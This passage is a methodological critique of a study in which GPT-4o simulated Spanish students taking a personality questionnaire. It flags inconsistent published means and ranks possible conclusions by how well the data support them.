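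Two of the published figures need checking before anyone reuses them. The fourth scale, which measures the tendency to present oneself favourably, has a reported mean of 0.61 for the simulated Spanish sample, but the means for the five fields of study combine to 1.58. In the human sample, women's psychoticism is listed with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.67. The women's and men's means combine to the overall 1.71 only if these two numbers are swapped. After the swap, the human gender difference that GPT-4o seemed to reproduce is borderline (p ≈ .05).

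The difference between women and men in neuroticism is easier to defend. Women scored 0.58 points higher than men in the human sample, and simulated women scored 0.58 to 1.19 points higher than simulated men across the six languages. This comparison requires only that GPT-4o's thresholds be the same for its male and female personas, not that they match people's. That requirement is also untested.

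These results could support the following sentences, in decreasing order of safety:

- "GPT-4o, answering in Spanish as 826 students it had described itself, scored 2.35 points lower on extraversion than a published Spanish sample. We did not test whether the items work in the same way for both." The data support this as it stands.
- "Simulated women scored higher on neuroticism than simulated men in all six languages, as women did in the Spanish sample." The data support the direction, but a claim that GPT-4o exaggerates the difference would also need comparable loadings and thresholds.
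- "GPT-4o's simulated students are less extraverted than Spanish students." This is plausible, but it needs item-level human data and an invariance test.
- "Language models are more neurotic than people." The data do not support this, because they come from one model playing students, and the sign of the gap depends on the language of the questionnaire.
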